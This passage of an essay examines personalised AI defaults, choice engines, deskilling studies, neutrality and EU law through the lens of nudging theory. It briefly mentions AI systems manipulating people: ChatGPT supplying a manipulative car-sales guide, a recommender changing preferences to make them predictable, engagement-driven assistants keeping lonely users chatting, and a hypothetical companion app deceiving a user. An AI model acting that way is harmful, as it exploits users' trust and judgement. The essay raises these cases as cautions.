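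None of these experiments tested a personalised default. A message has to be read to work, whereas a default can work because the user never thinks about it. The small effect in political conversations is therefore reassuring about tailored arguments, but we can infer little from it about a system that learns which dinner a user will accept without objecting.

### What happens to the override

Personalised suggestions make it harder for a user to know when there is a default to override, even though she can still type "with chicken, please". If an assistant suggests chickpeas to everyone who asks for a quick dinner, friends can compare notes, a journalist can test the assistant, and the company can state the rule in one sentence. But when everyone gets a different dinner, she can't work out why she got lentils by learning that her neighbour got chicken. The assistant could help by naming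 the assumption it made about her and by showing, on request, what it would suggest to someone it knew nothing about.

How the system responds to a refusal also matters. Google Maps changes the route after a missed turn but keeps the destination the driver entered. If a user asks for chicken, a recipe assistant could conclude that she likes chicken. It could also conclude that chickpeas were the wrong way to get her to eat less meat, and suggest a mushroom burger the next day. Both responses fit Mills's definition, but in the second case she has overridden only a suggestion, and the company still aims to get her to eat less meat.

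Repeated suggestions can succeed even when each one is easy to refuse. Suppose a user who wants meat gives in to a plant-based suggestion one time in ten. Over ten evenings with a new suggestion each time, the chance that she gives in at least once is about 65 percent. One meatless dinner hardly matters, but the man with the job offer could turn it down after giving in just once to an assistant that keeps finding new ways to suggest he stay near his family.

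#### When the prediction produces the preference

A system that learns from past choices also learns from the effects of its own defaults. Imagine a user who has no preference about what she eats and accepts the assistant's suggestion four times out of five. If the assistant suggests plant-based dinners by default, after a few months she will have chosen them about 80 percent of the time, and it will predict that she prefers them. If the default had been meat, it would have predicted just as strongly that she prefers meat. Both predictions would look accurate, but they would mostly reflect the influence of the default.

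Her tastes may also change to fit the prediction, as happened with some of the people who came to prefer Bing after being paid to use it. Mills quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does best by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable". The argument is about incentives, and Mills cites no experiment that measures how often preferences change this way. But a company that rewards its system whenever a user keeps a default has the same problem, because the system gets the same reward whether it matched her existing taste or changed it.

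The company could sometimes show her two dinners side by side and learn only from what she picks. Her pick would be a small active choice and better evidence than another accepted suggestion. But this would add to the burden of experimentation that Mills describes, since the assistant would have to include dinners it predicts she will dislike.

Sunstein accepts that predictions based on the past can keep people from learning. In the paper *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he says that the value of developing one's own preferences may favour active choice. Doerfler thinks Sunstein concedes too much, since a film service could reserve a small share of its suggestions for something unfamiliar, such as contemporary Scandinavian films. He adds that people who face thousands of titles on their own often fall back on another Bond film, so a good personalised default might teach them more than choosing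 does.

This is convincing for films, where a bad suggestion wastes an evening, but less so for decisions that can change the course of a life. Suppose the assistant favours family because the man has talked about his parents every week for a year. The anti-perfectionist has less to object to, because the assistant is no longer promoting its makers' ideal. But the man may be considering the job because he wants to live differently, and a year of old conversations is poor evidence about that. Sunstein would also rule out a system that casts people's votes for the party they supported last time, even if it were nearly always right, because he thinks voters should be engaged and thinking. Doerfler replies that many real voters are neither. That may be so, but voting by default would take away an occasion for them to become engaged and think about their choice.

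### People whom a common default would fail

A single default for everyone also has risks, which these objections can obscure. Mills mentions a message designed to encourage saving that backfired for a minority, who took it as permission to spend more now. This effect would not show up in an average, but a system that detected it could stop sending them the message.

Suppose the personalised system is right for 95 percent of the users whom the common default suited and 70 percent of those whom it didn't, so that it is again right for 85 percent overall. If half of mismatched users switch, the average loss falls from 6 to 1.8 among users whom the common default didn't suit, and rises from 0 to 0.3 among the others. Someone who cares about how losses are distributed therefore has a stronger reason to favour personalisation than someone who looks only at the average.

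Personalised defaults can be accurate overall and still fail minorities. If 5 percent of users avoid pork for religious reasons, a system that recognises none of them can still be right for 95 percent of users. A company that claims its defaults protect minorities would have to report errors for each group, and it has the least data about the smallest groups.

Money also affects who benefits. Sunstein asked people whether they would want a system that automatically buys household goods when they run out. Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly said yes, but a nationally representative sample was much less keen. Sunstein suggests the students may have been more comfortable with the technology because they were young. Doerfler points out that they were probably also richer. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47 percent of Americans said they couldn't cover a $400 emergency, or could do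 so only by borrowing or selling something. For them, the timing of a $20 purchase can matter, and a system that correctly predicts which toilet paper they want may still buy it when they can't afford it.

Some people would also rather not have a company infer who they are. A woman who keeps kosher may be glad that her assistant never suggests pork, but unhappy that the company worked out her religion from her shopping. If the assistant asked her what she doesn't eat, the default would still fit her, and she would know what the company had based it on.

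## Choice engines and the user's capacity to judge

An assistant can also ask a user a few questions and work out the rest. Sunstein calls an AI system a choice engine if it recommends options suited to a person and corrects for missing information and bias. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for at least eight hours on a charge.

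A choice engine can recommend options as well as filter them. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A buyer who thinks mainly about today's price may take the cheaper car. The engine could show her the ten-year cost and mark the efficient car "Best For You", while still listing the other.

Sunstein wants such systems partly because measures that treat everyone alike often miss the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same flaw, and in one large sample the average person would have paid about $1 not to see them. A choice engine could show a warning only to people it would help.

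Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. One might only offer a menu, while another recommends an option, adds "are you sure?" prompts and extra clicks, or forbids some choices. Sunstein's claim that people stay free is most convincing for engines that do no more than recommend.

He would also let an engine consider harm to other people. It could rank cars using an estimate of the damage done by each ton of carbon, then show the ranking with and without that estimate. A recipe assistant could do the same with animal welfare, so the user could see how much the company's concern for animals had changed the list. But somebody would have to decide how to weigh a chicken's suffering against the convenience of a meal, and people disagree about that far more than about fuel costs.

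### Who knows best

*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) connects choice engines to John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended free choice partly on grounds of knowledge. Mill thought that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders, who have to rely on general assumptions. Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among people in particular places, and that no central planner can collect it.

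An AI system may weaken this argument for leaving people alone, because it can have a better record of someone's spending, health and repeated mistakes than they have themselves. Sunstein still wants people to have a high degree of freedom to choose, because they care about different things. He thinks a choice engine can respect their autonomy and dignity while helping them avoid mistakes.

Buyers' mistakes are hard to identify, even with cars. Sunstein cites a study in which buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car that saved them a dollar in fuel. But he also cites research in which buyers responded strongly to petrol prices, and other work in which telling them about fuel costs did not change what they bought. Some buyers may care more about comfort than about fuel.

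Sunstein warns that a choice engine that relies on a few facts, such as age and income, may give crude advice. It may also have biases, whether familiar human ones or new ones that nobody anticipates. And its designers may want to exploit people's weaknesses. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it suggested showing buyers even more expensive cars first and letting them take the car home until it felt like theirs. He wants legislators to update consumer protection law, and suggests restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

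### What choosing does for the chooser

While these warnings concern engines that work badly or serve the wrong people, Brendan McCord objects to engines that work well in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He points out that Mill had another argument for free choice, which doesn't depend on people knowing best. Mill thought that judgement and moral preference develop only through use, as muscles do. A woman who buys the car an engine recommends may get a better car, but she hasn't practised weighing price against comfort or working out what she wants. This hardly matters for one purchase, but McCord argues that if she makes every important decision this way for ten years, she will lose the judgement that makes refusing the advice worthwhile, even though she is still free to refuse it.

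McCord also objects to the standard that choice engines use, which is what people would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. As with preference purification, somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. An engine might classify a late-night sandwich as a lapse when the user considers it the best part of her day. He adds that the user may come to accept the engine's standard as her own, and that this will feel to her like self-improvement. The better the engine's advice seems, the more she defers to it and the less practice she gets at judging it.

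This objection is weaker than McCord suggests, because people without a choice engine don't weigh everything either. They ask a friend who knows about cars, take the first decent option, or follow custom, which is what Mill himself complained about. Someone who spends less time on cars may spend more on decisions she cares about. McCord's argument is much stronger for the man with the job offer. If he accepts an assistant's claim that staying is best for him, he hasn't worked out how much his family matters to him, and nobody else can settle that for him.

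The freedom to refuse still has some value when a user's judgement is poor. A user who has lost the habit of comparing recipes can still reject one she dislikes. But the company would have less reason to treat her acceptance as agreement, since she may no longer be able to tell whether the advice is good for her. McCord adds that such a person would also be easy for a manipulative engine to exploit.

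### Learning from separate choices

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, shares the concern about individual judgement but also asks how a whole society learns. Scientists choose their own problems and criticise one another's results. Buyers and sellers respond to prices that no single person sets. In both cases, many people acting separately and correcting their mistakes produce knowledge that no planner had at the start, a process Koralus calls decentralised adaptive learning.

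A default depends on someone's view of how the world works at the time. In Koralus's example, many employees once had pensions based on their final salary, so it made sense to accept what they were given without much thought. When those arrangements changed, the same habit left people poorly prepared. Automatic enrolment in an index fund may suit them now, but it doesn't make them any better at noticing when circumstances change again.

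AI could extend such defaults to nearly every decision. If most people made their choices through systems that shared one model of the world, few would try the options that model ranked low, and errors in it could last a long time. Sellers would also have a stronger incentive to exploit the model's criteria, and some firms already offer to help businesses appear in ChatGPT's answers. Koralus also thinks personalisation would make public criticism harder.

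The danger that AI advice will narrow what people try depends on how centralised the systems are. Several competing engines with different criteria would preserve some variety, and people who choose for themselves also copy one another. Koralus argues that this narrowing could happen but does not measure whether it has.

Koralus proposes that assistants should work more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to persuade her of a particular answer. The aim is a judgement that she would keep if she considered a suitable range of further questions. He calls this erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek word for a question).

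Koralus imagines being in a hurry and ordering fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, a choice he would stand by after reflection. If he saw a large sign about today's most popular dish, he might worry about missing out and order that instead, even though popularity isn't what he cares about. The sign adds information but leaves him with a choice he is less likely to stand by.

He doesn't want an assistant to question everything, because nobody could live like that. Someone who has stocked her fridge carefully can eat what is in it. So a default may be fine for an ordinary dinner, and questions are more useful to the man with the job offer.

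But the choice of questions can steer him too. "Would you regret being away as your parents grow old?" and "Would you regret never having tried?" are both fair questions, and an assistant that asks only one favours one answer. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views influence which questions she raises. He wants users to control their assistants and choose which communities' questions the assistants draw on. This would reduce the company's influence, though a user might choose a community that asks only the questions he likes.

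### Evidence from a maths class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI help weakens people's own abilities. The researchers gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two maths assistants built on GPT-4, or neither. GPT Base imitated ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning and gave hints without directly revealing the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

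| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The hints prevented most of the harm, but students who had them did no better on the exam than students who practised alone, despite much higher practice grades. A student or teacher who saw only the practice grades would have badly misjudged both assistants. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

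The trial is old by AI standards: it took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may be better tutors, but they are also better at doing the homework. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in learning between model versions, though the versions it discusses are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

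### Newer experiments on skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fractions or reading questions, and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the model without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

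| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first study | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second study | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first study probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could pass by using the AI. The second study fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second study could have been due to chance.

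How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second study, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the 77 percent solved by people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the model, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89 percent, well above the group that never had it, although both groups had practised alone. This suggests that the more able or determined participants tended to rely on AI less.

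These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody lost a long-held skill. The participants who took answers had missed some practice and perhaps got used to quick results. The Turkish students likewise learned less of a new topic. Both results give more support to McCord's concern that people may never develop an ability than to his claim that they will lose one they already have. He also cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI while believing they were faster. This shows that the programmers misjudged how much AI helped them, but it doesn't show that they lost skill.

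Other work suggests that AI doesn't have to reduce learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, maths scores rose by 17 percent with help written by ChatGPT and by about 2 percent with no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the effect seems to depend on who does the thinking. It adds that the effect at scale is still unknown, because trials are small and companies' usage data don't show what people learn.

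### A default that makes users think

This evidence gives some support for having an assistant offer a student a hint before the solution. But GPT Tutor was designed to withhold the answer, so its hints were closer to a rule than to a default. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning, in a programme that also barred the AI from giving answers. When Liu and colleagues let people ask for anything, most asked for answers. A student who can say "just tell me" may therefore lose much of the protection that the Turkish students had.

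Making the answer slightly harder to get might help students learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and people who put in more independent effort improved more. But participants chose whether to ask, so these differences don't prove that making help harder to get improves learning. Making the answer harder to get would also make the hints harder to override, which weakens the claim that students are free to refuse them.

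A gentler approach is to make people notice what they are doing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested several interface designs and found that feedback on how someone is approaching a task, called metacognitive feedback, reduced the tendency to hand the work to the AI. An assistant could tell a student that she has asked for full solutions to the last four problems, then give her the fifth if she still wants it.

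None of this research measures moral judgement. Researchers can count how many people solve a fraction problem correctly, but they have no correct answer for the man deciding whether to move abroad, and he may need years to find out whether he chose well. It is also unclear whether moral judgement works like arithmetic. Someone who hears good advice may learn to notice considerations she would have missed, as people do from friends and novels.

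A trial could give some adults an assistant that recommends decisions and others one that asks questions, then compare both groups after several years with people who had neither. Researchers could ask everyone to work through unfamiliar dilemmas without AI and record which considerations they noticed, whether they could explain their choices, and whether they changed their minds when they heard a good objection. The researchers would have to avoid scoring people on agreement with their own moral conclusions, since that would build a contested view of the good life into the test.

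## Which goods a default may promote, and who may set it

An assistant that asks questions instead of recommending an answer still promotes a value, people's ability to run their own lives. Moles argues that anti-perfectionists can accept this. He would let a government nudge people to do their duty to others or to act on aims they already have, but not towards a way of life on the grounds that it is better, even if it is.

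### Duties to others

The state may enforce some duties, such as the duty to pay tax, with penalties. Moles sees no objection to nudging people to pay. Where a nudge works, he prefers it to a heavier threat, partly because someone who pays freely is acting on her own sense of justice.

He thinks people also have duties that the state can't or shouldn't enforce:

- Some duties apply only if others do their share. Nobody has to subsidise coffee for colleagues who never pay, so Moles would accept a picture of watching eyes beside the office honesty box if it gets everyone contributing. He suggests that protecting the environment may be a duty of this kind.
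- Some duties come with a right against force, as Moles thinks the duty to help fight poverty does.
- Some duties are impossible to police because nobody can see the breach. Moles's example is the duty not to act on unconscious racial or sexual bias, which many people breach without knowing it.

An assistant could help with the last of these. When a manager asks it to compare job applicants, it could apply the same criteria to each unless she asks for something else.

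### Aims people already have

Moles borrows his argument about autonomy from Rawls, who thought rational people would agree in advance to some protection against their own foolishness. Most people want to survive a car crash, so they have reason to accept a seat-belt rule. But a rule binds everyone, including people it doesn't suit. Betty, another smoker in Moles's examples, wishes she didn't smoke but values the struggle against the craving, even though she usually loses. A smoking ban would end that struggle, but she could ignore a nudge.

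Moles also imagines a case in which some Catholics believe they should avoid sex before marriage but seldom manage it, and a government finds a nudge that helps them and that everyone else can easily resist. He sees nothing wrong with using it because, although the ideal is contested, the government would be helping people live by an ideal they already hold.

The same reasoning would let an assistant suggest fish on Fridays to a user who has said she is trying to keep Lent, or give extra weight to family when the man with the job offer has asked it to. It doesn't justify doing either for every user.

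Some anti-perfectionists think the state should not even promote autonomy. Moles replies that helping people live by their own ideals is different from choosing those ideals for them, and that people who don't value autonomy may not care whether anyone nudges them. The second claim is doubtful, because a father who expects his daughter to obey him may care a great deal if her AI assistant keeps asking what she wants.

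### Harm and majorities

*Nudging Within Political Liberalism* defends two other grounds for nudging by governments. "Liberal nudging" makes a law work better when it is already justified because it prevents harm to others, as when a tax reminder says that nine out of ten people pay on time. "Democratic nudging" steers people towards what a majority has said it wants in a referendum or a sound survey, as long as the rest can realistically do otherwise. The article's example is organ donation in Germany, where more than 80 percent of people favour donating but only around 10 percent do.

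The appeal to majorities permits much more than Moles would. If most citizens said in a survey that people should put family first, a government could apparently make that the default, within the limits of its constitution. The article acknowledges that this part of its case isn't Rawlsian. A citizen who reasonably rejects the majority's ideal has the same complaint whether 51 or 90 percent of people hold it. The argument is safer when respondents say what they want for themselves, as with organ donation, because the default then serves aims most of them hold.

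The article's argument also relies on people opting out of defaults whose goals they don't share. The article cites evidence that they do, but the Medicare patients who kept badly fitting drug plans show that people sometimes stay with a default that doesn't suit them.

### Whether the recipe default passes

No law requires people to eat less meat, so liberal nudging can't justify a plant-based default. Democratic nudging could justify it if most people said they wanted to eat less meat, but it would justify chicken just as well if most people wanted chicken. Anyone who wants the default for the animals' sake therefore needs an argument from duty, which would go roughly like this:

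1. Buying meat harms animals, or harms people by warming the climate.
2. People therefore have a duty to eat less of it, though nobody should force them to.
3. Every reasonable person must accept this duty, whatever her ideal of a good life.
4. A default that is easy to refuse is an acceptable way to help people do their duty.

The default passes Moles's test if all four claims are true, but it fails if the company's reason is that a vegetarian life is purer or more refined, because the company is then promoting an ideal of living.

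The claim about reasonable people is hardest to defend in the case of animals. In Rawls's sense, a reasonable person is willing to live with her fellow citizens on fair terms, and someone can do that while believing that chickens matter very little. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong but left it outside his theory of justice. A defender of the default can reply that nearly everyone objects to causing suffering for no good reason, and that this objection, like the objection to assault, is not an ideal of how to live. But people who agree on this still disagree about whether cheap meat is a good enough reason. Their shared judgement gives more support to a default against the cruellest products, such as eggs from caged hens, than to one against all meat.

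In *Positive Alignment*, a proposal for AI that actively helps people live well, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call it "increasingly untenable" to define flourishing in purely human terms. They point to growing evidence of sentience in animals, including some invertebrates, and want developers to weigh animals' flourishing against human prosperity. Such evidence supports the claim that farming harms animals, but it doesn't determine how much weight a person must give that harm.

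The climate argument starts from a premise that is easier to defend, because the victims of climate change include other people, whose claims no reasonable person can ignore. The dispute is over whether individuals have a duty to eat less meat. A single dinner makes no noticeable difference, and on Moles's view the duty may not apply until enough others do their share. A user might also say that she does her share by not flying.

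The reason for a default affects which recipe it promotes. Chicken causes far lower emissions than beef, so a default chosen for the climate might replace a beef stew with a chicken one. But a cow provides as much meat as a great many chickens, so that swap could be terrible for animals. A company that cites both climate and animal welfare would have to decide what to do when they conflict.

### Whether a company is bound like a state

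All these limits were designed for governments. A company can't imprison anyone, and nobody has to use its assistant. Free societies routinely let private bodies promote contested ideals. A vegan restaurant, for example, serves no meat, and people who want a steak can eat elsewhere.

This defence works well for a vegan society's recipe app, whose users know what they are getting, but less well for a general assistant. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a nudge too slight to notice in one conversation can still change many decisions. A user whose assistant holds a year of her notes can't leave as easily as a diner can, and a pupil may have no say at all.

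Other assistants may have the same tilt. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) cite research in which most language models of the time leaned liberal, and they warn that a few large companies hold much of the industry's power. But they don't measure how hard it is for users to switch, and a market with several strong competitors can change quickly.

Competition disciplines companies only over things customers notice, and in the search-engine experiment about a third of people never thought about their default. Competition can also reward the wrong things. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how a recommendation system treats a user's wish for meaningful connection as "engagement", which the company then counts as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. An assistant that encouraged lonely people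 to keep chatting might score very well on those measures.

Fisher and colleagues hold that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to AI developers. They say little to defend this step. But two of their reasons for wanting neutrality are that it respects people's autonomy and that it is hard to know which view is best. Neither reason depends on force, so if they are good reasons for a government to be neutral, they are reasons for a company too. They matter more as a company reaches more people and as its users find it harder to leave.

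A company has less licence than a government in one respect, because even a company with a billion users can't point to a law or a vote to justify its nudges, as a government can. *Nudging Within Political Liberalism* explicitly excludes consumers and employees from its justification, and suggests that nudges in markets may need extra transparency.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, even for a company that tries not to take sides. A moderate position is still a position, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. On the technical side, models learn from biased text and biased graders. Because a model's answers vary by chance, one that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided reply.

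"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" takes from Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and proposes eight ways to get closer to it. The paper is about politics, but its techniques can also be applied when a user asks what to cook.

| Technique | What the assistant or company would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to suggest a dish | Useless to a hungry user |
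| Avoidance | Talk about cooking times without naming a dish | Nearly as useless |
| Reasonable pluralism | Offer dishes with and without meat | Longer replies, and someone must decide what counts as reasonable |
| Output transparency | Suggest the curry and say that the choice reflects a view about animals | The suggestion may still sway her |
| Uniform neutrality | Give everyone the same suggestion | Ignores what each user wants |
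| Reflective neutrality | Suggest meat to meat-eaters and lentils to vegetarians | Reinforces existing habits |
| System transparency | Publish the rule and how often each kind of dish comes up | Few users will read it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leave different assistants to lean different ways | Works only if such assistants exist and people know how they lean |

Two of these techniques conflict, since a company can't give everyone the same answer and also fit its answer to each person. An instruction to "be neutral" therefore doesn't specify what a company should build. Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing by context. It seems right to offer two dishes to someone choosing dinner, and to set out the considerations on both sides for someone deciding whether to take a job abroad.

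Their tests suggest that developers have some control over how often a model takes sides. Asked for political opinions, GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99 percent of its replies, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent. These models are now old. GPT-4o also classified the replies, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75 percent of a small sample, but the gap is too wide for classification errors to explain all of it. Developers who say that neutrality is impossible therefore have a poor excuse for a strong tilt, as the canteen director did in saying that someone has to pick.

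### Guidance that users authorise

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want assistants to be more than neutral. They think that avoiding harm leaves out much of what AI could do for people. They recognise that their programme could turn into paternalism, especially if a system hides its values and pushes users towards them. To guard against this, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help bring what she does now into line with her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals or enforces them on her behalf.

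By this standard, a student authorises hints when she turns on a study mode, but not when the company gives them to her because it thinks learning is good for her, even if she can ask for the answer. Keeping a default counts as authorising it only if she knew about it and had some occasion to decide. Companies that took this distinction seriously would need to offer many more active choices than they do now.

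It is unclear how the contrast applies to animals. A user can authorise an assistant to help her eat less meat, but if she doesn't, nobody has consented on behalf of the animals she eats. Laukkonen and colleagues want both user-authored goals and consideration for animals, but they don't explain which should take priority when the two conflict. They also leave open who has the standing to define flourishing, naming individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

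One proposed answer to disagreement is to have many centres of oversight instead of a few laboratories. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity and run it on top of a general model. An online community could elect a council to set the tone and limits of the assistants it uses, and members who disliked the result could leave and start their own version. Independent auditors would check whether each package matched its stated values.

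Some companies have consulted the public. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited about a thousand people to draft principles for a model, and the model trained on them showed less social bias without losing ability. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec where respondents disagreed with it, though it rejected some of their proposals. Both exercises resemble democratic nudging, except that each company decided what to do with the results.

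Nobody has tested the larger scheme at scale, as Laukkonen and colleagues more or less admit. Its weak point is that users who never pick a package will get the base model's behavior, and the evidence on defaults suggests that there will be many of them. Someone would still have to choose that default, and a market in packages would not determine who. A child whose parents choose the package is no freer to leave than the pupil with the school's app, though parents may have a better claim to decide than a company does.

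### Requiring a default by law

A legislature could set the default instead. Häyry, Ahola-Launonen and Takala (2023), in *Let the Chips Fall!*, point out that a government may have to coerce some people in order to nudge others, which the usual defence of nudging leaves out. A shop that puts fruit at eye level and crisps lower down leaves its customers free to buy either. But many shopkeepers won't rearrange their shelves unprompted, since they may doubt that it pays or that their customers' diets are any of their business. If the government orders them to, with penalties for refusing, it coerces the shopkeepers, even though the customers remain free.

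For Häyry and colleagues, whether such orders are acceptable depends on one's political theory. Libertarians must reject them, because they interfere with how people run their businesses. Utilitarians will accept them if the gain in health outweighs the nuisance, and republicans will if the orders come from a democratic process under the rule of law. But anyone who accepts them has accepted coercion for the sake of health, and can't reject taxes or subsidies merely because they aren't nudges.

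A law that made every assistant suggest plant-based dinners first would have the same structure. The user could still ask for chicken, but the company could not choose another default. This may be a small imposition on a giant company, but it would be a large one on the owner of a barbecue-recipe app. The law might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Fisher and colleagues note that companies have free-speech rights there, and that recent Supreme Court rulings treat their content-moderation decisions as protected speech. Whether an assistant's answers have the same protection is a separate question.

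The limits on states would also apply in full, because the state would be choosing the value. On Moles's account, a legislature could perhaps require assistants for schoolchildren to give hints before answers, to protect the children's ability to run their own lives later. It could not require assistants to favour family life for its own sake. China's mandate goes further. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, its law requires generative AI and recommendation systems to align with the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party.

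### European law in late 2026

The European Union restricts how companies may influence people, but it has no general rule about which values a default may promote. Two laws already in force are the most relevant.

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. That version need not be the default, so the law guarantees users an override but leaves them to find it themselves. Both rules apply to platforms or search engines, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category.

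The AI Act applies more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again with a requirement of significant harm. An AI system that defaults to a chickpea curry without saying so would hardly meet that standard, but a companion app that used deception to cut a lonely user off from her family might.

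On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital businesses (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it before it becomes law (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*). A companion proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

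Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a ban on options that consumers have to reject, such as pre-ticked boxes and extra items placed in the basket. Consumers could also turn off features such as autoplay. The proposal itself sets a default for children by requiring games to keep in-app currencies switched off until someone turns them on. The game companies would be in the same position as the shopkeepers, though few people will object to protecting children from overspending.

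A supermarket that added oat milk to every basket without being asked would probably break the ban on added items, even if its aim was to protect cows. The ban would probably not affect an assistant that only suggests a recipe, because it adds nothing to anyone's basket.

Software that shops for people is a harder case. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that the proposal would give consumers clearer rights when AI agents buy on their behalf. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect people well where agents are involved. If a shop preselects beef mince and a customer's agent leaves it selected, a court may have to decide whether she could have been manipulated by a page she never saw.
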